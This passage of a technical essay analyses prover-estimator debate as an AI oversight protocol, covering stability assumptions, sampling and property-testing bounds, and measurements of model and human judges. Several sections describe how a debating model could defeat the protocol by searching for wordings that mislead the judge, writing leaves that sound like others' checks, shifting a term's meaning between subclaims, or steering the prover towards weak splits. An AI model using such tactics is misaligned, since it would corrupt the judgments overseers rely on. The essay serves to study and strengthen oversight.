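The method requires a monotone judge, one for whom an extra true subclaim never counts against the claim. A judge who becomes suspicious when all the evidence agrees is not monotone. Blanc and colleagues prove that without this assumption, the number of queries can grow exponentially with the size of the certificate. Exponential growth can also occur with a monotone function if the experimenter sees only random examples and can't choose the edits.

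Another possible assumption limits how the subclaims interact. *Separating QMA from the QCMA Hierarchy* gives a bound for rules whose output is a polynomial with values between 0 and 1. Their fractional block sensitivity is at most π²/4 times the square of the polynomial's degree. For a judge who only adds up weighted evidence, the degree is 1 and the bound is about 2.5, however many subclaims there are. If pairs of subclaims interact, the degree is 2 and the bound rises to about 9.9, which is almost useless for ten subclaims because ρ can't exceed 10 in that case.

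### Sampling splits from a debate

An experimenter who can't calculate ρ for every split can still put an upper limit on the violation rate by sampling splits at random. If 1 per cent of splits broke the bound, a random sample of 300 would have a 4.9 per cent chance of containing no violations. So if all 300 pass, the experimenter can say with 95 per cent confidence that the violation rate is at most about 1 per cent.

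This assumes that the check on each split would catch a violation. If it catches only half of them, the limit doubles to 2 per cent. If the experimenter reverses only one subclaim at a time, every four-of-five claim passes, so no number of passes gives any evidence about violations of that kind.

A low violation rate per combining step can still affect many debates. A tree with width 5 and depth 3 has 1 + 5 + 25 = 31 combining steps, and ρ-stability has to hold at all of them. If each step independently has a 1 per cent chance of a violation, about 73 per cent of trees (0.99^31) have no violations and about 27 per cent have at least one.

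| Width and depth | Combining steps per tree | Trees with a violation, at 1% per step | Steps to check in 59 trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 2 | 6 | 6% | 354 |
| 5 and 3 | 31 | 27% | 1,829 |
| 10 and 3 | 111 | 67% | 6,549 |
| 5 and 4 | 156 | 79% | 9,204 |

The last column is for an experimenter who samples complete trees. If 59 trees all pass, at most 5 per cent of trees contain a violation, with 95 per cent confidence, whether or not violations cluster. An experimenter who samples individual splits needs to account for clustering. With 31 splits per tree, a 1 per cent violation rate among splits could affect as few as 1 per cent of trees, if every split in those trees fails, or as many as 31 per cent, if no tree has more than one violation. Nor can the experimenter treat 310 splits from ten trees as independent samples. If all ten trees pass, the experimenter can conclude only that at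 most 26 per cent of trees contain a violation, at the same confidence level.

A debate with three levels passes through only three combining steps, so a random route would meet a violation about 3 per cent of the time at the 1 per cent rate. But the honest prover always pursues the subclaim on which the estimator's error is largest. An estimator that knows where the weak split is can therefore lead the prover to it by making its largest error there, which makes 27 per cent the relevant figure.

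The amount of testing needed depends on which of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' results one wants to use. If every split is stable on 95 per cent of questions, and the prover can answer every subclaim on 95 per cent, the completeness guarantee covers at least 90 per cent of questions. Testing 59 trees could support the stability condition. The training result requires much more testing. For 95 per cent correct answers with ρ = 4 and three levels, it allows at most one unstable question in 25,600. Confirming that limit would take about 76,700 complete trees without a violation, or 2.4 million splits at width 5.

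Refuting the stability assumption would take far less data than confirming it. If only one question in 25,600 were unstable, a random sample of 100 would have about a 0.4 per cent chance of including an unstable one. A single confirmed violation in such a sample would therefore be strong evidence that the training result doesn't apply.

### Results from property testing

Property testing studies what a limited number of queries can reveal about an unknown function. One much-studied property is close to the Lipschitz condition in doubly-efficient debate. A function of n bits is c-Lipschitz if flipping any one bit changes its output by at most c. If a judge's answers are independent and flipping any one of them changes the final probability by at most c, then any K above cn satisfies the debate condition. For an average of n answers, c is 1/n, so any K above 1 is enough. For a majority vote,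 c is 1, so this bound only guarantees the condition for K above n, which is too loose to be useful.

*Optimal bounds for monotonicity and Lipschitz testing over hypercubes and hypergrids* (Chakrabarty and Seshadhri, 2012) analyses a test that picks random pairs of n-bit inputs differing in one bit and compares the outputs. A change above c proves that the function isn't c-Lipschitz. If the test finds no such change, the function may still violate the condition, but it is probably close to one that doesn't. To rule out functions that would need changes to more than a fraction s of their values to become c-Lipschitz, the test uses a number of queries proportional to n/s. The paper also reports an earlier lower bound, which shows that the number of queries must grow at least in proportion to n.

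In a debate, a rule can be close to a Lipschitz function and still be unstable at the correct answers. A conjunction of ten subclaims returns yes for only one of its 1,024 possible lists of answers, the one in which every subclaim is true. Changing that single value gives a rule that always returns no, which is perfectly stable. A test that tolerates changes to 1 per cent of values may therefore pass the conjunction. Yet if all ten subclaims are true, the correct answers form the one list that returns yes, and ρ is 10.

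Averaging over random inputs can even rank rules in the wrong order. *Approximating the influence of a monotone Boolean function in O(√n) query complexity* (Ron, Rubinfeld and colleagues, 2011) studies average sensitivity, the expected number of single reversals that would change the output when the input is random. It shows that simple sampling can estimate average sensitivity, I, with about n/I queries, and that about √n/I queries are enough for many monotone functions. A conjunction of ten subclaims has an average sensitivity of only 0.02, while a majority of 101 has an average sensitivity of about 8. When all the subclaims are true, however, ρ is 10 for the conjunction and just under 2 for the majority.

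An experimenter can reduce this problem by sampling inputs close to the correct answers. *Testing Lipschitz Property over Product Distribution* (2012) gives a test that measures distance under any distribution in which the bits are independent. If each of the ten subclaims is true with probability 0.95, the all-true list has 60 per cent of the weight, so it no longer counts as a rare exception. But an estimator's errors may not be independent, so passing the test still doesn't cover the error patterns that matter most for ρ.

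The simple test is also unsuitable for a judge who is only approximately Lipschitz, because it may reject a function over one small violation. Accepting approximately Lipschitz functions while rejecting those further from Lipschitz seems much harder. The tester in *Local Lipschitz Filters for Bounded-Range Functions with Applications to Arbitrary Real-Valued Functions* (2023) distinguishes functions within a given distance of being Lipschitz from those more than 2.01 times as far away, but the number of queries it makes grows faster than any fixed power of n.

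A similar difficulty arises in research on differential privacy, a guarantee that a program's output reveals little about any one person's data. Gilbert and McMillan (2018) show in *Property Testing for Differential Privacy* that if a verifier can efficiently confirm a privacy guarantee from the program's outputs, someone can also efficiently break it. They conclude that either the verifier has to accept a weaker guarantee or the program's owner has to provide more information or access. Their proof doesn't cover debate, but an experimenter has a similar choice between settling for a statement about most splits and finding out what the combining rule is.

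*Pain-Free Random Differential Privacy with Sensitivity Sampling* (Rubinstein and Aldà, 2017) estimates a program's sensitivity from samples and obtains a weaker privacy guarantee, which holds with high probability over the data instead of for every possible dataset. Such a guarantee suits the completeness theorem, which allows a small share of questions to be unstable.

### Estimating the judge's errors without an answer key

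All of this concerns how answers combine, but Irving's protocol requires a limit on how often the judge is wrong. The protocol lets one debater overwrite the judge's answers to a fraction ε of questions. Irving wanted assumptions about people that experiments could verify. In the comments, Wei Dai asked how anyone could verify ε when many of the questions we would want people to answer have no known correct answer.

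One of Irving's two replies was that spending more can sometimes produce more accurate answers, for example by giving a team of experts more time. If researchers also know the distribution of questions, which he said is hard to know, they can compare ordinary judges with the team and learn something about ε. What they learn depends on how accurate the team is. If an ordinary judge disagrees with the team on 6 per cent of yes-or-no questions and the team is wrong on 2 per cent, the judge is wrong on between 4 and 8 per cent. To use the 8 per cent figure, researchers need an independent reason to believe that the team's error rate is 2 per cent.

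Irving's other reply was to choose the largest ε that keeps the protocol competitive. Researchers would pick a task, such as AI safety research, raise ε until the protocol started to hinder progress, and then lower it a little. He admitted that this option "isn't amazing". The resulting ε may be smaller than the judge's true error rate. If progress stalls at 3 per cent and people are wrong on 5 per cent of questions, the protocol can't protect against all their mistakes.

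Rewordings offer a partial answer to Dai, because, like the repeat baseline, they can reveal errors without an answer key. Suppose a judge answers two wordings of the same yes-or-no question. Whenever the answers differ, exactly one of them is wrong. If they differ on a fraction D of questions, the error rates for the two wordings add up to at least D, so the average error is at least D/2. More exactly,

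average error = D/2 + share of questions that the judge gets wrong under both wordings.

The experimenter can measure D but not the last term. If the answers differ on 12 per cent of questions, the average error could be anywhere from 6 per cent to 94 per cent. The experiment can therefore refute a claim that ε is 5 per cent. No value of D, even zero, can confirm that claim, because a judge who is misled by the same false belief every time will be perfectly consistent.

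Even a refutation needs a large enough sample. With 60 disagreements in 500 questions, the 95 per cent lower limit on D is 9.6 per cent, so the lower limit on the error is 4.8 per cent, which is too low to refute the 5 per cent claim. With 120 in 1,000, the lower limit on the error rises to just over 5 per cent, which refutes it. If some pairs aren't two versions of the same question, the experimenter also has to subtract their share from D before halving it.

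More wordings can give a tighter bound. If a judge answers yes to three of five wordings and no to two, at least two of the answers (40 per cent) are wrong. Comparing the same answers in pairs gives D = 60 per cent and a bound of only 30 per cent.

### The questions that trained debaters produce

An error rate also depends on which questions the experimenter samples. Irving distinguishes the natural distribution, such as the questions people normally receive, from the one that trained debaters produce at the leaves, which might include strange questions that almost never occur naturally. If people are wrong on 1 per cent of natural questions, debaters who ask only those questions can make them wrong every time. If no question came up in debate more than ten times as often as it does naturally, the error rate could be at most 10 per cent, but the protocol doesn't impose such a limit.

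An advantage of the induced distribution, as Irving points out, is that researchers always know it, because they can run the trained debaters and record what they ask. They could send a random sample of these leaves to an expert team. If the judge answered all 116 leaves in a sample correctly, researchers could be 95 per cent confident that its average error on that distribution was below 2.56 per cent, the margin for ρ = 2.5 and three levels. The sample reflects the wording the prover has learned to use, but further training can change the questions, so researchers would have to repeat the measurement.

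Random rewordings don't reproduce this kind of learning. Suppose one wording in a thousand makes the judge accept a false leaf. An experimenter who tries 20 random wordings has a 2 per cent chance of finding one, while a prover that tries 5,000 during training has a 99 per cent chance.

An experimenter can approximate a debate more closely by training a prover to look for wordings that mislead the judge, then testing those wordings on fresh runs. Each wording that still misleads the judge gives a lower bound on the judge's worst-case error. If the search fails, a prover with more training or a better search method might still find one.

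## What existing measurements of judges show

In most recent experiments, judges graded summaries, chose the better of two answers, or ruled on a claim after reading arguments about it, rather than answering the leaves of a debate. The results show how consistent these judges are, and sometimes how accurate. None of the experiments measures ρ, because none reversed the answers to a set of subclaims and asked the judge for a new conclusion.

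### Rewording a model judge's instructions

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) is the closest match to the rewording experiment described earlier. This benchmark tested 25 model judges on 880 items with existing human labels. Each judge saw each item under two instructions with the same meaning, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" Each judge also saw items again under an unchanged instruction, as a baseline. The main result is how much less often a judge agreed with itself across the two wordings than across identical repeats.

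| Task | What the judge decides | Items | Average agreement lost to rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | A rating for a summary, from 1 to 5 | 250 | 18.1 points |
| Factuality | Whether a statement is correct | 250 | 5.7 points |
| Preference | Which of two responses is better | 130 | 4.5 points |
| Relevance | Which of two passages better answers a query | 250 | 3.4 points |

The coherence figure is large mainly because a five-point scale gives a verdict more ways to change. When Bellibatlu and colleagues counted ratings of 4 and 5 as high and the rest as low, the loss fell to 7.4 points. A debate judge answers yes or no at a leaf, so the factuality task is the closest one here to the judge's work.

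Seven of the 25 judges came from one company and may share weaknesses. After allowing for this, only the losses on coherence and factuality were clearly above 2 points, the smallest effect the researchers considered meaningful. They chose that threshold after seeing the first judge's results. Larger models were not reliably steadier. Three Qwen models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters lost 6.0, 4.2 and 4.4 points on factuality. The judges were mostly small or mid-sized, and none came from OpenAI.

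For a yes-or-no task, the loss of agreement estimates the average squared shift in the probability of yes. The 4-point excess in the invented example with acceptance rates of 90 and 70 per cent is the same quantity. A loss of 5.7 points could therefore come from a shift of about 24 points on every statement, or from a complete change of answer on 5.7 per cent of them. Complete changes probably account for most of the loss, because all but one of the judges ran at a temperature of zero, which makes a model give its most likely answer nearly every time, and many hardly ever gave different answers to identical text. Claude Haiku gave the same factuality verdict on every repeat but changed its answer on 11 of the 250 statements when the instruction changed.

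A judge that rates identical text inconsistently can seem unaffected by rewording. One DeepSeek judge gave the same coherence rating 63.0 per cent of the time on identical text and 62.8 per cent of the time across wordings, a loss of 0.2 points. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore excluded from their averages any result where a judge agreed with itself on identical text less than 90 per cent of the time. They also ran Claude Haiku through an agent harness, software that sent it items in batches of fifty. With the harness, its disagreement on factuality rose from 4.4 to 10.0 per cent across wordings and from zero to 9.0 per cent on identical text. The loss they attribute to wording fell from 4.4 points to 1.0, even though the judge had become less consistent overall.

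Some judges didn't always give a verdict. On the relevance task, which uses medical passages, a Claude Sonnet judge declined about a quarter of the requests and gave unreadable answers to another 22 per cent. The oracle in the proofs always returns a bit, so a real protocol would need a rule for these cases. A prover might also learn which wordings make the judge decline.

In all these tests, the researchers reworded the instruction and kept the item the same. In prover-estimator debate, the designer would fix the instruction and the prover would write the leaf. The losses therefore show how much the oracle depends on the designer's wording of the instruction, which the designer might choose without much thought. They don't show how much a prover could gain by choosing its words.

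The Lipschitz condition in doubly-efficient debate compares two judges by the largest change in probability on any single question. If a new instruction turns even one certain yes into a certain no, the largest change is 1. For any Lipschitz constant K of 1 or more, the condition then allows the final answer to change completely. An experimenter therefore can't use it to show that a debate would survive the new instruction, even if the judge's other answers all stay the same.

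Some pairs of instructions may also ask for different judgements. Weng and colleagues used annotators to check this, while Bellibatlu and colleagues relied on automatic checks of features such as the permitted answers, and published all the templates so that readers could check them. In an earlier version of the benchmark, which Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew, one template asked whether a response contained errors, so "no" meant the response was accurate. A judge that understood both instructions in the pair would have appeared to contradict itself.

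### One result against the leaf-error margin

With ρ = 2.5 and three levels of splitting, a leaf error of 2.56 per cent is enough to eliminate the honest prover's guarantee. The factuality result allows a rough comparison. Rewording the instruction lowered the average judge's agreement by 5.7 points, so its verdicts under the two wordings differed on at least 5.7 per cent of statements. If an unreadable answer counts as wrong, its error averaged over the two wordings was at least half that rate, or 2.85 per cent, which is slightly above the 2.56 per cent threshold.

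The same figure would be well inside the 6.4 per cent margin for a shallower debate with two levels of splitting. Nobody has measured ρ for the arguments that debaters would actually use, so the choice between these two margins is arbitrary.

How Bellibatlu and colleagues ran the judge also affects the lower bound on its error. On the same statements, Claude Haiku's total disagreement across wordings implies an average error of at least 2.2 per cent when they called the model directly and at least 5 per cent when they used the harness. These bounds fall on opposite sides of the three-level margin.

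The statements are a poor sample of leaves. They come from TruthfulQA, a dataset that tests whether models repeat common human falsehoods, whereas a debate is supposed to narrow a dispute to something as simple as a version number. The judges were also all models, so the result can't show how often a person would be wrong. Even an accurate error rate for real leaves wouldn't test ρ-stability.

Disagreement between wordings can also badly understate a judge's error. The most accurate judge on this task, gemini-3.7-flash, was wrong about 4 per cent of the time, but its verdicts under the two wordings differed on only 2.4 per cent of statements, which implies an error of at least 1.2 per cent. An experimenter without the labels might therefore have wrongly hoped that this judge was within the margin. If the 4 per cent figure is an average over both wordings, the judge was wrong under both on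 about 2.8 per cent of statements. Taking a majority over several phrasings, as *How to Avoid Debate* suggests, would probably leave most of those errors in place.

### Changing the instructions in a debate

Less evidence comes from judges who read whole debates. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem and argued for it. A second model, the critic, could agree or disagree. A weaker judge then decided whether the solution was correct. The paper compares this setup with consultancy, in which the proposer argues alone.

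With one pair of Qwen models on programming problems, the critic raised the judge's macro-F1 score by 14.0 points over consultancy. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies correct and incorrect solutions. When the researchers simplified the judge's instructions, the advantage fell to 7.3 points because the judge's score rose after consultancy but hardly changed after debate. With a pair of gpt-oss models, the advantage went from 1.4 points to −1.6, and neither figure was statistically distinguishable from zero. The researchers didn't rerun the other three pairs with the simplified instructions.

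A simpler instruction may also require less of the judge, so this edit isn't a pure rewording. The result doesn't bear directly on a condition in the prover-estimator proof either, because the judge was reading speeches. But it does affect how to interpret other experiments, because about half of debate's apparent advantage over consultancy depended on how the researchers had instructed the judge in the consultancy condition. A researcher who varied the instructions only in the debate condition would have seen almost no effect and might have called the result robust.

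Elasky and colleagues also compared full debates with versions that stopped after the opening speeches. In the three pairs where debate helped, the judge gave both versions the same verdict 94 to 99 per cent of the time. The rebuttals therefore changed at most 1 to 6 per cent of verdicts, and some of those might have changed on a repeat anyway.

The critic's presence changed how some judges worked. In a sample of correct verdicts, the gpt-oss judge checked the solution for itself 67 to 82 per cent of the time when only the proposer spoke, but only 16 to 31 per cent of the time with a critic, when it tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead. A prover could exploit this by writing a leaf that sounds like a report of someone else's check, such as "two engineers have confirmed that the server runs version 2.3". The judge might then accept it without looking at the lock file.

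### Order, padding and repeated votes

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) measures how often model judges change their verdicts after edits that leave the content of two competing answers unchanged. On 419 pairs written to be difficult for model judges, swapping the order of the answers changed 32.0 per cent of the verdicts of the smallest Qwen model and 14.7 per cent of those of MiniMax-M2.7, a much more accurate judge. Adding innocuous padding also had less effect on the more accurate judges. These rates are not corrected for how often a judge changes its verdict when the same comparison is repeated, although the judges ran at a setting that leaves little randomness in their output.

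A leaf in prover-estimator debate is a single claim, so the judge's decision on it can't depend on the order of two answers. Order matters in debates like those Barnes and Christiano adopted, where the judge picks the better of two answers. Padding could affect both kinds of debate, since a prover can also write a longer leaf.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether a judge could correct its own mistakes if they asked it repeatedly and took the majority verdict. The smallest Qwen model was right 46.3 per cent of the time with one vote and 48.2 per cent with five. The extra votes hardly helped because the errors were strongly correlated, at 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. By the formula for the effective number of votes, five votes with a correlation of 0.66 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent votes.

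This weakens the case for asking the same model about a leaf many times, or for treating its repeated answers as separate evidence. It matters less for voting across different phrasings, which Yang and colleagues didn't test.

### Debate results without logs

Yang and colleagues found the largest changes when pairs of judges held a structured debate, in which they could rebut each other for up to three rounds. When the smallest Qwen model was paired with a much stronger one, accuracy rose by up to 31.7 percentage points between the first round and the final verdict. Pairs of similar judges gained 0.5 to 5.0 points.

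The researchers warn against attributing these gains to the arguments. Their software had to extract a verdict, A or B, from each model's reply. If it couldn't read the first reply, it recorded an A, and if it couldn't read a later one, it kept the previous verdict. It didn't save the replies or record these failures.

Suppose a judge is right 80 per cent of the time, but half of its first-round replies are unreadable and are recorded as A, which is correct in half of those cases. Its recorded first-round accuracy is 65 per cent. If every last-round reply is readable, recorded accuracy rises to 80 per cent, and the debate appears to have improved accuracy by 15 points even though the judge never changed its mind.

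Recorded verdicts could also appear to stay the same when the judge had changed its mind, because an unreadable later reply leaves the earlier verdict in place. If the same thing happens after a reversal in an experiment measuring ρ with a judge who combines the answers, a sensitive block looks harmless and the estimate of ρ is too low. Saving every reply takes little work compared with repeating the experiment.

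### People who change their minds after a debate

Two studies recorded how people answered a factual question before and after a debate. The question and its correct answer stayed the same, so a change of answer is neither a rewording effect nor the result of a reversal edit. What the person learned from the arguments may be a good reason to change.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people online and asked them about ten scientific and technological topics, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror molecules. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate or questioned a single AI consultant, and then answered the same question again or, in one condition, a related one. Some also discussed their answers with others. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of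 Controversial Claims*, collected 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions on claims about COVID-19, with 68 people who held either mainstream or sceptical views about the disease.

| Study and condition | Sessions | Changed from right to wrong | Changed from wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 92 | 4.3% | 20.7% |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 80 | 22.5% | 20.0% |
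| Rahman and colleagues, debate, mainstream judges | 232 | 8.6% | 15.5% |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy, mainstream judges | 227 | 22.9% | 15.4% |
| Rahman and colleagues, debate, sceptical judges | 216 | 10.6% | 17.6% |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy, sceptical judges | 221 | 14.9% | 19.9% |

For the COVID-19 study, some of these figures are calculated from the total share of changed answers and the change in accuracy. In each group, people changed their answers less often after a debate than after consultancy, and a larger share of the changes were corrections. After a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent in the study by Carro and colleagues and from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent in the other study.

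Counting all changed answers together doesn't separate corrections from other changes, so it can make improvement look like instability. In the first row of the table, 23 people (25 per cent) changed their answer, and 19 of them went from wrong to right. Judges who ignored the arguments would have scored zero on a measure of instability, but their accuracy would have stayed at 41.3 per cent.

The studies didn't ask people the same question twice with nothing in between, so they have no true repeat baseline. The COVID-19 study comes close, with 225 consultancy sessions in which the consultant argued for the answer the person had already given. Rahman and colleagues report that 89.6 per cent of people who started out right stayed right, and 18.9 per cent of those who started out wrong became right. About 14 per cent of people therefore changed their answer even though the only speaker agreed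 with them. Weaknesses they found in the consultant's evidence may have persuaded some of them, so this figure probably isn't all noise. But it suggests that an experimenter who rewords a claim for human judges should expect many changes that have nothing to do with the wording.

A correct consultant persuaded 74.7 per cent of people who had been wrong, and an incorrect one persuaded 50.7 per cent of people who had been right. People did respond to the quality of the evidence, but the second rate is worrying for any protocol in which the judge hears only one side. The error rate for a leaf in prover-estimator debate may be much lower, because a leaf is shorter than a consultancy session and should be easier to check.

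Carro and colleagues also used model judges, with mixed results. Starting from the models' own beliefs, debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though that drop could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent.

The researchers then instructed some judges to hold a true or false general belief about the topic. Before any debate, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the correct statement 91.4 per cent of the time when given a true belief and 13.1 per cent when given a false one. This difference is much larger than any loss that Bellibatlu and colleagues found, but the instruction supplied a false claim, as the invented disagreement in *Jagged Judges* did. It also told the judge to answer from the assigned point of view, so some wrong answers may reflect following the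 instruction more than belief.

Discussion among several judges could introduce another kind of verdict shift. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority after a debate changed their answer during discussion 25.1 per cent of the time, compared with 8.2 per cent for judges in the majority. When the panel had to agree, 53.8 per cent of minority judges gave way. A designer who puts each leaf to several judges should therefore collect their votes before they see one another's answers.

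### Rewording for human judges

In *Cognitive Science*, a list of research priorities, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asks for experiments on how small perturbations affect oversight protocols with human subjects. It places them among questions on which it is "not aware of prior work". Neither of the human studies above edited the arguments to see whether verdicts would change. Carro and colleagues swapped the order of the debaters, but they did so to balance out any effect of order, not to measure it.

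People often choose differently when the same options are described as gains or as losses. The best-known experiments on these framing effects ask people to choose between policies or gambles. Such choices are preferences, which have no correct answer, so an experimenter can't convert the results into a leaf error.

AISI describes stability as the requirement that small changes in inputs shouldn't produce drastically different outputs. This description is broader than ρ-stability, since it would also fit an experiment that only changes the wording of the leaves.

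A rewording experiment with human judges would need more people than the studies above. Someone who sees both wordings may remember the first, so showing each wording to a different group is safer. Suppose people accept a true leaf 87.5 per cent of the time with one wording and 82.5 per cent with the other. If each person judges the leaf once, the experiment needs about 800 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference. Carro and colleagues had 507 people across all five of their conditions.

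AISI notes that people can judge whether an expert is trustworthy from cues such as tone and confidence, even when they don't understand the subject. When two texts make the same claim but one sounds more confident, a judge who trusts that one more may be relying on a cue that has worked well with human experts. But training a prover to win can reward it for sounding confident whether or not its claim is true. An experimenter could test for this by comparing how well the prover's expressed confidence predicts its accuracy before and after that training.

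## What a failed check would imply

When a test of a debate violates the bound, the designer may have set ρ too low, which mainly reduces usefulness. Or the judge's answers may depend on wording, which threatens safety when it happens at the leaves. Or the prover may have used a fragile argument when a sturdier one existed, which may do no harm once the prover switches to the sturdier one.

### When ρ is too low

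The designer has to choose ρ before the debate because ρ sets the stakes. For example, a true claim that needs all five of its subclaims to hold, with one level of splitting, has a true ρ of 5. If the designer has set the protocol to ρ = 2, the initial reward is 1/4, the first round counts for half, and the judge's answer counts in full.

An estimator can exploit this. It gives the main claim a probability of 1, which is correct, and then reports that exactly one subclaim is false, with a one in five chance for each. The honest prover follows the strategy in the completeness proof, so it says "too low" about every true statement:

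- It earns the initial reward of 0.25, because the estimator agrees with its answer.
- It loses 0.5 in the first round, because every draw from the estimator's report contains a false subclaim and so makes the main claim false.
- It gains 0.2 from the judge, who confirms a subclaim to which the estimator gave a probability of 0.8.

The total is −0.05, although the theorem seemed to guarantee at least 0.25. A prover who wrongly answered no and then said every probability was about right would earn zero, which is more than the proof's strategy earns against this estimator.

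Other honest strategies do better. A prover who calls the first probability about right, and only the second too low, earns 0.45. But the prover can't rely on this, because an estimator could give the main claim a probability of zero and then report correctly on all five subclaims, in which case the prover earns nothing.

An honest prover can protect itself against both estimators by choosing at random. Suppose it says "too low" about the main claim 40 per cent of the time and "about right" otherwise, and the estimator reports on the subclaims before seeing which answer the prover chose. Let e be the estimator's error about the main claim and m the chance that its report makes the claim false. The prover's average gain in the first round is 0.4 × 0.5 × (e − m), or 0.2e − 0.2m. At least one subclaim has an error of m/5 or more, so the prover gains at least 0.2m from the judge. Adding the initial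 reward of 0.25(1 − e) brings the total to at least 0.25 − 0.05e, which is never below 0.2.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues don't analyse what happens when ρ is set incorrectly, but this reasoning extends to deeper debates. If the true value is ρ′, a prover who says "too low" or "too high" in round k with probability (ρ/ρ′)^k averages at least the smaller of 1/ρ^(d+1) and 1/ρ′^d. If the protocol uses ρ = 4 and three levels (d = 3), this prover's guarantee stays at 1/256 when the true value is 6 and falls to 1/1,000 when it is 10. So a small violation defeats the published strategy, but not necessarily every honest strategy.

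Soundness still holds if the check fails, because its proof treats ρ only as a number in the payoff rules. But soundness limits the prover's average reward and doesn't stop the prover from giving wrong answers. In this protocol the prover always answers yes or no, so someone has to notice when its rewards are too low and stop trusting it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using the prover's average payoff to judge the success of training. In the example, if the estimator plays as well as soundness requires and the error term η is 0.01, an average payoff of 0.24 implies that at least 92 per cent of the prover's answers are correct.

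Small guaranteed rewards are hard to measure, though. With ρ = 4 and three levels, the payoff to detect is 1/256. If the estimator's confidence in each leaf is 90 per cent and the prover always bets, the last round alone has a standard deviation of 0.3. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of 1/256 would then take about 590,000 debates.

### The price of a higher ρ

Raising ρ to 5 restores the guarantee in the example, but at a value of 1/25, or 0.04. It also makes soundness harder to achieve. With three levels, doubling ρ divides the guaranteed reward by 16 and multiplies the bound on the estimator's circuit size, a measure of the computation it may need, by 256. Doubling ρ also multiplies the number of debates needed for a useful training signal by eight, since Brown-Cohen and colleagues put that number at roughly ρ^d.

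Splitting the claim differently can work better than raising ρ. The prover could divide the five subclaims into a group of two and a group of three, then keep dividing until each group contains one subclaim. Every split is then a conjunction of two claims, which satisfies ρ = 2, and three levels are enough. The guaranteed reward is 1/16, compared with 1/25 from raising ρ. The bound on the estimator's circuit size, ignoring constants, is about 350 times smaller, mainly because it grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per split. An experimenter who finds that a five-way split fails at ρ = 2 should therefore try smaller splits before changing the protocol.

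### When the judge's answers depend on wording

Suppose a claim about a new safety method needs support from at least six of ten experiments, but only five support it. The prover finds wordings that lead the judge to accept three of the others, so eight experiments support the claim according to the judge's answers. Reversing three of those eight answers would overturn the claim, so ρ is 8/3, and the argument passes a stability check at ρ = 3.

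The proof's guarantees then still hold, but for the judge's answers rather than the truth. A prover who falsely says the method works can average at least 1/9, and soundness limits the reward of a prover who correctly says it doesn't. The designer can't detect the error from the average payoff, which looks normal. Having the judge answer all ten leaves wouldn't reveal it either, because those answers lead to the same false conclusion.

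Better training can't fix this, because the full computation is already wrong, and training that perfectly reproduces it will also reproduce the error. These terms come from Irving's reply to Charlie Steiner in the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. Irving gave a similar example of a likely bias. Many organisations plan to use such methods to automate safety research, and people like to be optimistic that new safety schemes will work.

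Random judge errors can leave a bias that averaging does not remove. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, distinguish random errors from systematic ones and expect the random ones to average out over training. But a judge can only be wrong about a true leaf by saying no. Counting yes as 1 and no as 0, a judge that errs 5 per cent of the time gives an average answer of 0.95, however many debates it judges. Averaging removes the fluctuation but leaves the error of 0.05, which is more than the leaf-error margin for a three-level debate with ρ = 2.5.

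Researchers could correct this if the judge had the same known error rate λ on every leaf, true or false. They would replace its answer O, counted as 1 or 0, with

(O − λ)/(1 − 2λ).

With λ = 0.05, a yes counts as about 1.056 and a no as about −0.056, so true leaves average exactly 1 and false leaves exactly 0. A prover that chooses its words can defeat this correction by concentrating on the leaves and phrasings with the highest error rates.

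Wording can also lead a debate to a wrong answer even when the judge answers every leaf correctly. Buhl and colleagues warn that a prover might define the same term differently in different subclaims. In the pull-request example, "the server" could mean the live machine in one subclaim and a test copy in another. A judge who sees only one leaf wouldn't notice the change, and an experimenter who measured leaf errors would find none. Cross-examination lets one debater question the other about its earlier claims, which can expose such inconsistencies, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include it.

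### When only some arguments fail

The honest prover needs only one stable argument, so it may be able to replace an argument that fails the check. The coder's ten-step trace has ρ = 10, but the coder may be able to defend the code with tests instead. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe good test coverage as the kind of evidence their protocol requires, because a reviewer can doubt any one test and still be convinced by the set. If the claim stands when at least five of seven tests pass, and all seven do, ρ is 7/3.

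The tests may prove less than the trace did. If all the tests miss the same unusual input, every subclaim is true but the conclusion is false, which breaks the assumption behind soundness. A designer who replaces a fragile argument with a stable one has to check that the new combining rule gives the right answer. Otherwise, the replacement may turn a loss of usefulness into a loss of safety.

What a failed check implies also depends on who wrote the arguments. Training is supposed to steer the prover towards stable arguments, because unstable ones lose on average against an estimator that can exploit them. Arguments from an untrained model, or from people writing examples for an experiment, therefore give little evidence of which arguments a trained prover would choose.

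The published training result seems to apply only if almost every true claim has a stable argument. At ρ = 4 and three levels, its limit is one unstable question in 25,600. The limit is so strict because the proof allows for a loss of about one unit on each such question, which is 256 times the guaranteed reward.

An honest prover can avoid that loss by not betting. If it calls every probability about right, it keeps any initial reward and can't lose anything. Suppose it can recognise in advance the questions it can't argue stably, and they make up a share u of the total. Using this strategy for them and the proof's strategy for the rest, it averages at least (1 − u)/ρ^(d+1). With this figure in the equilibrium proof, the share of wrong answers after training is below

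u + 3ε,

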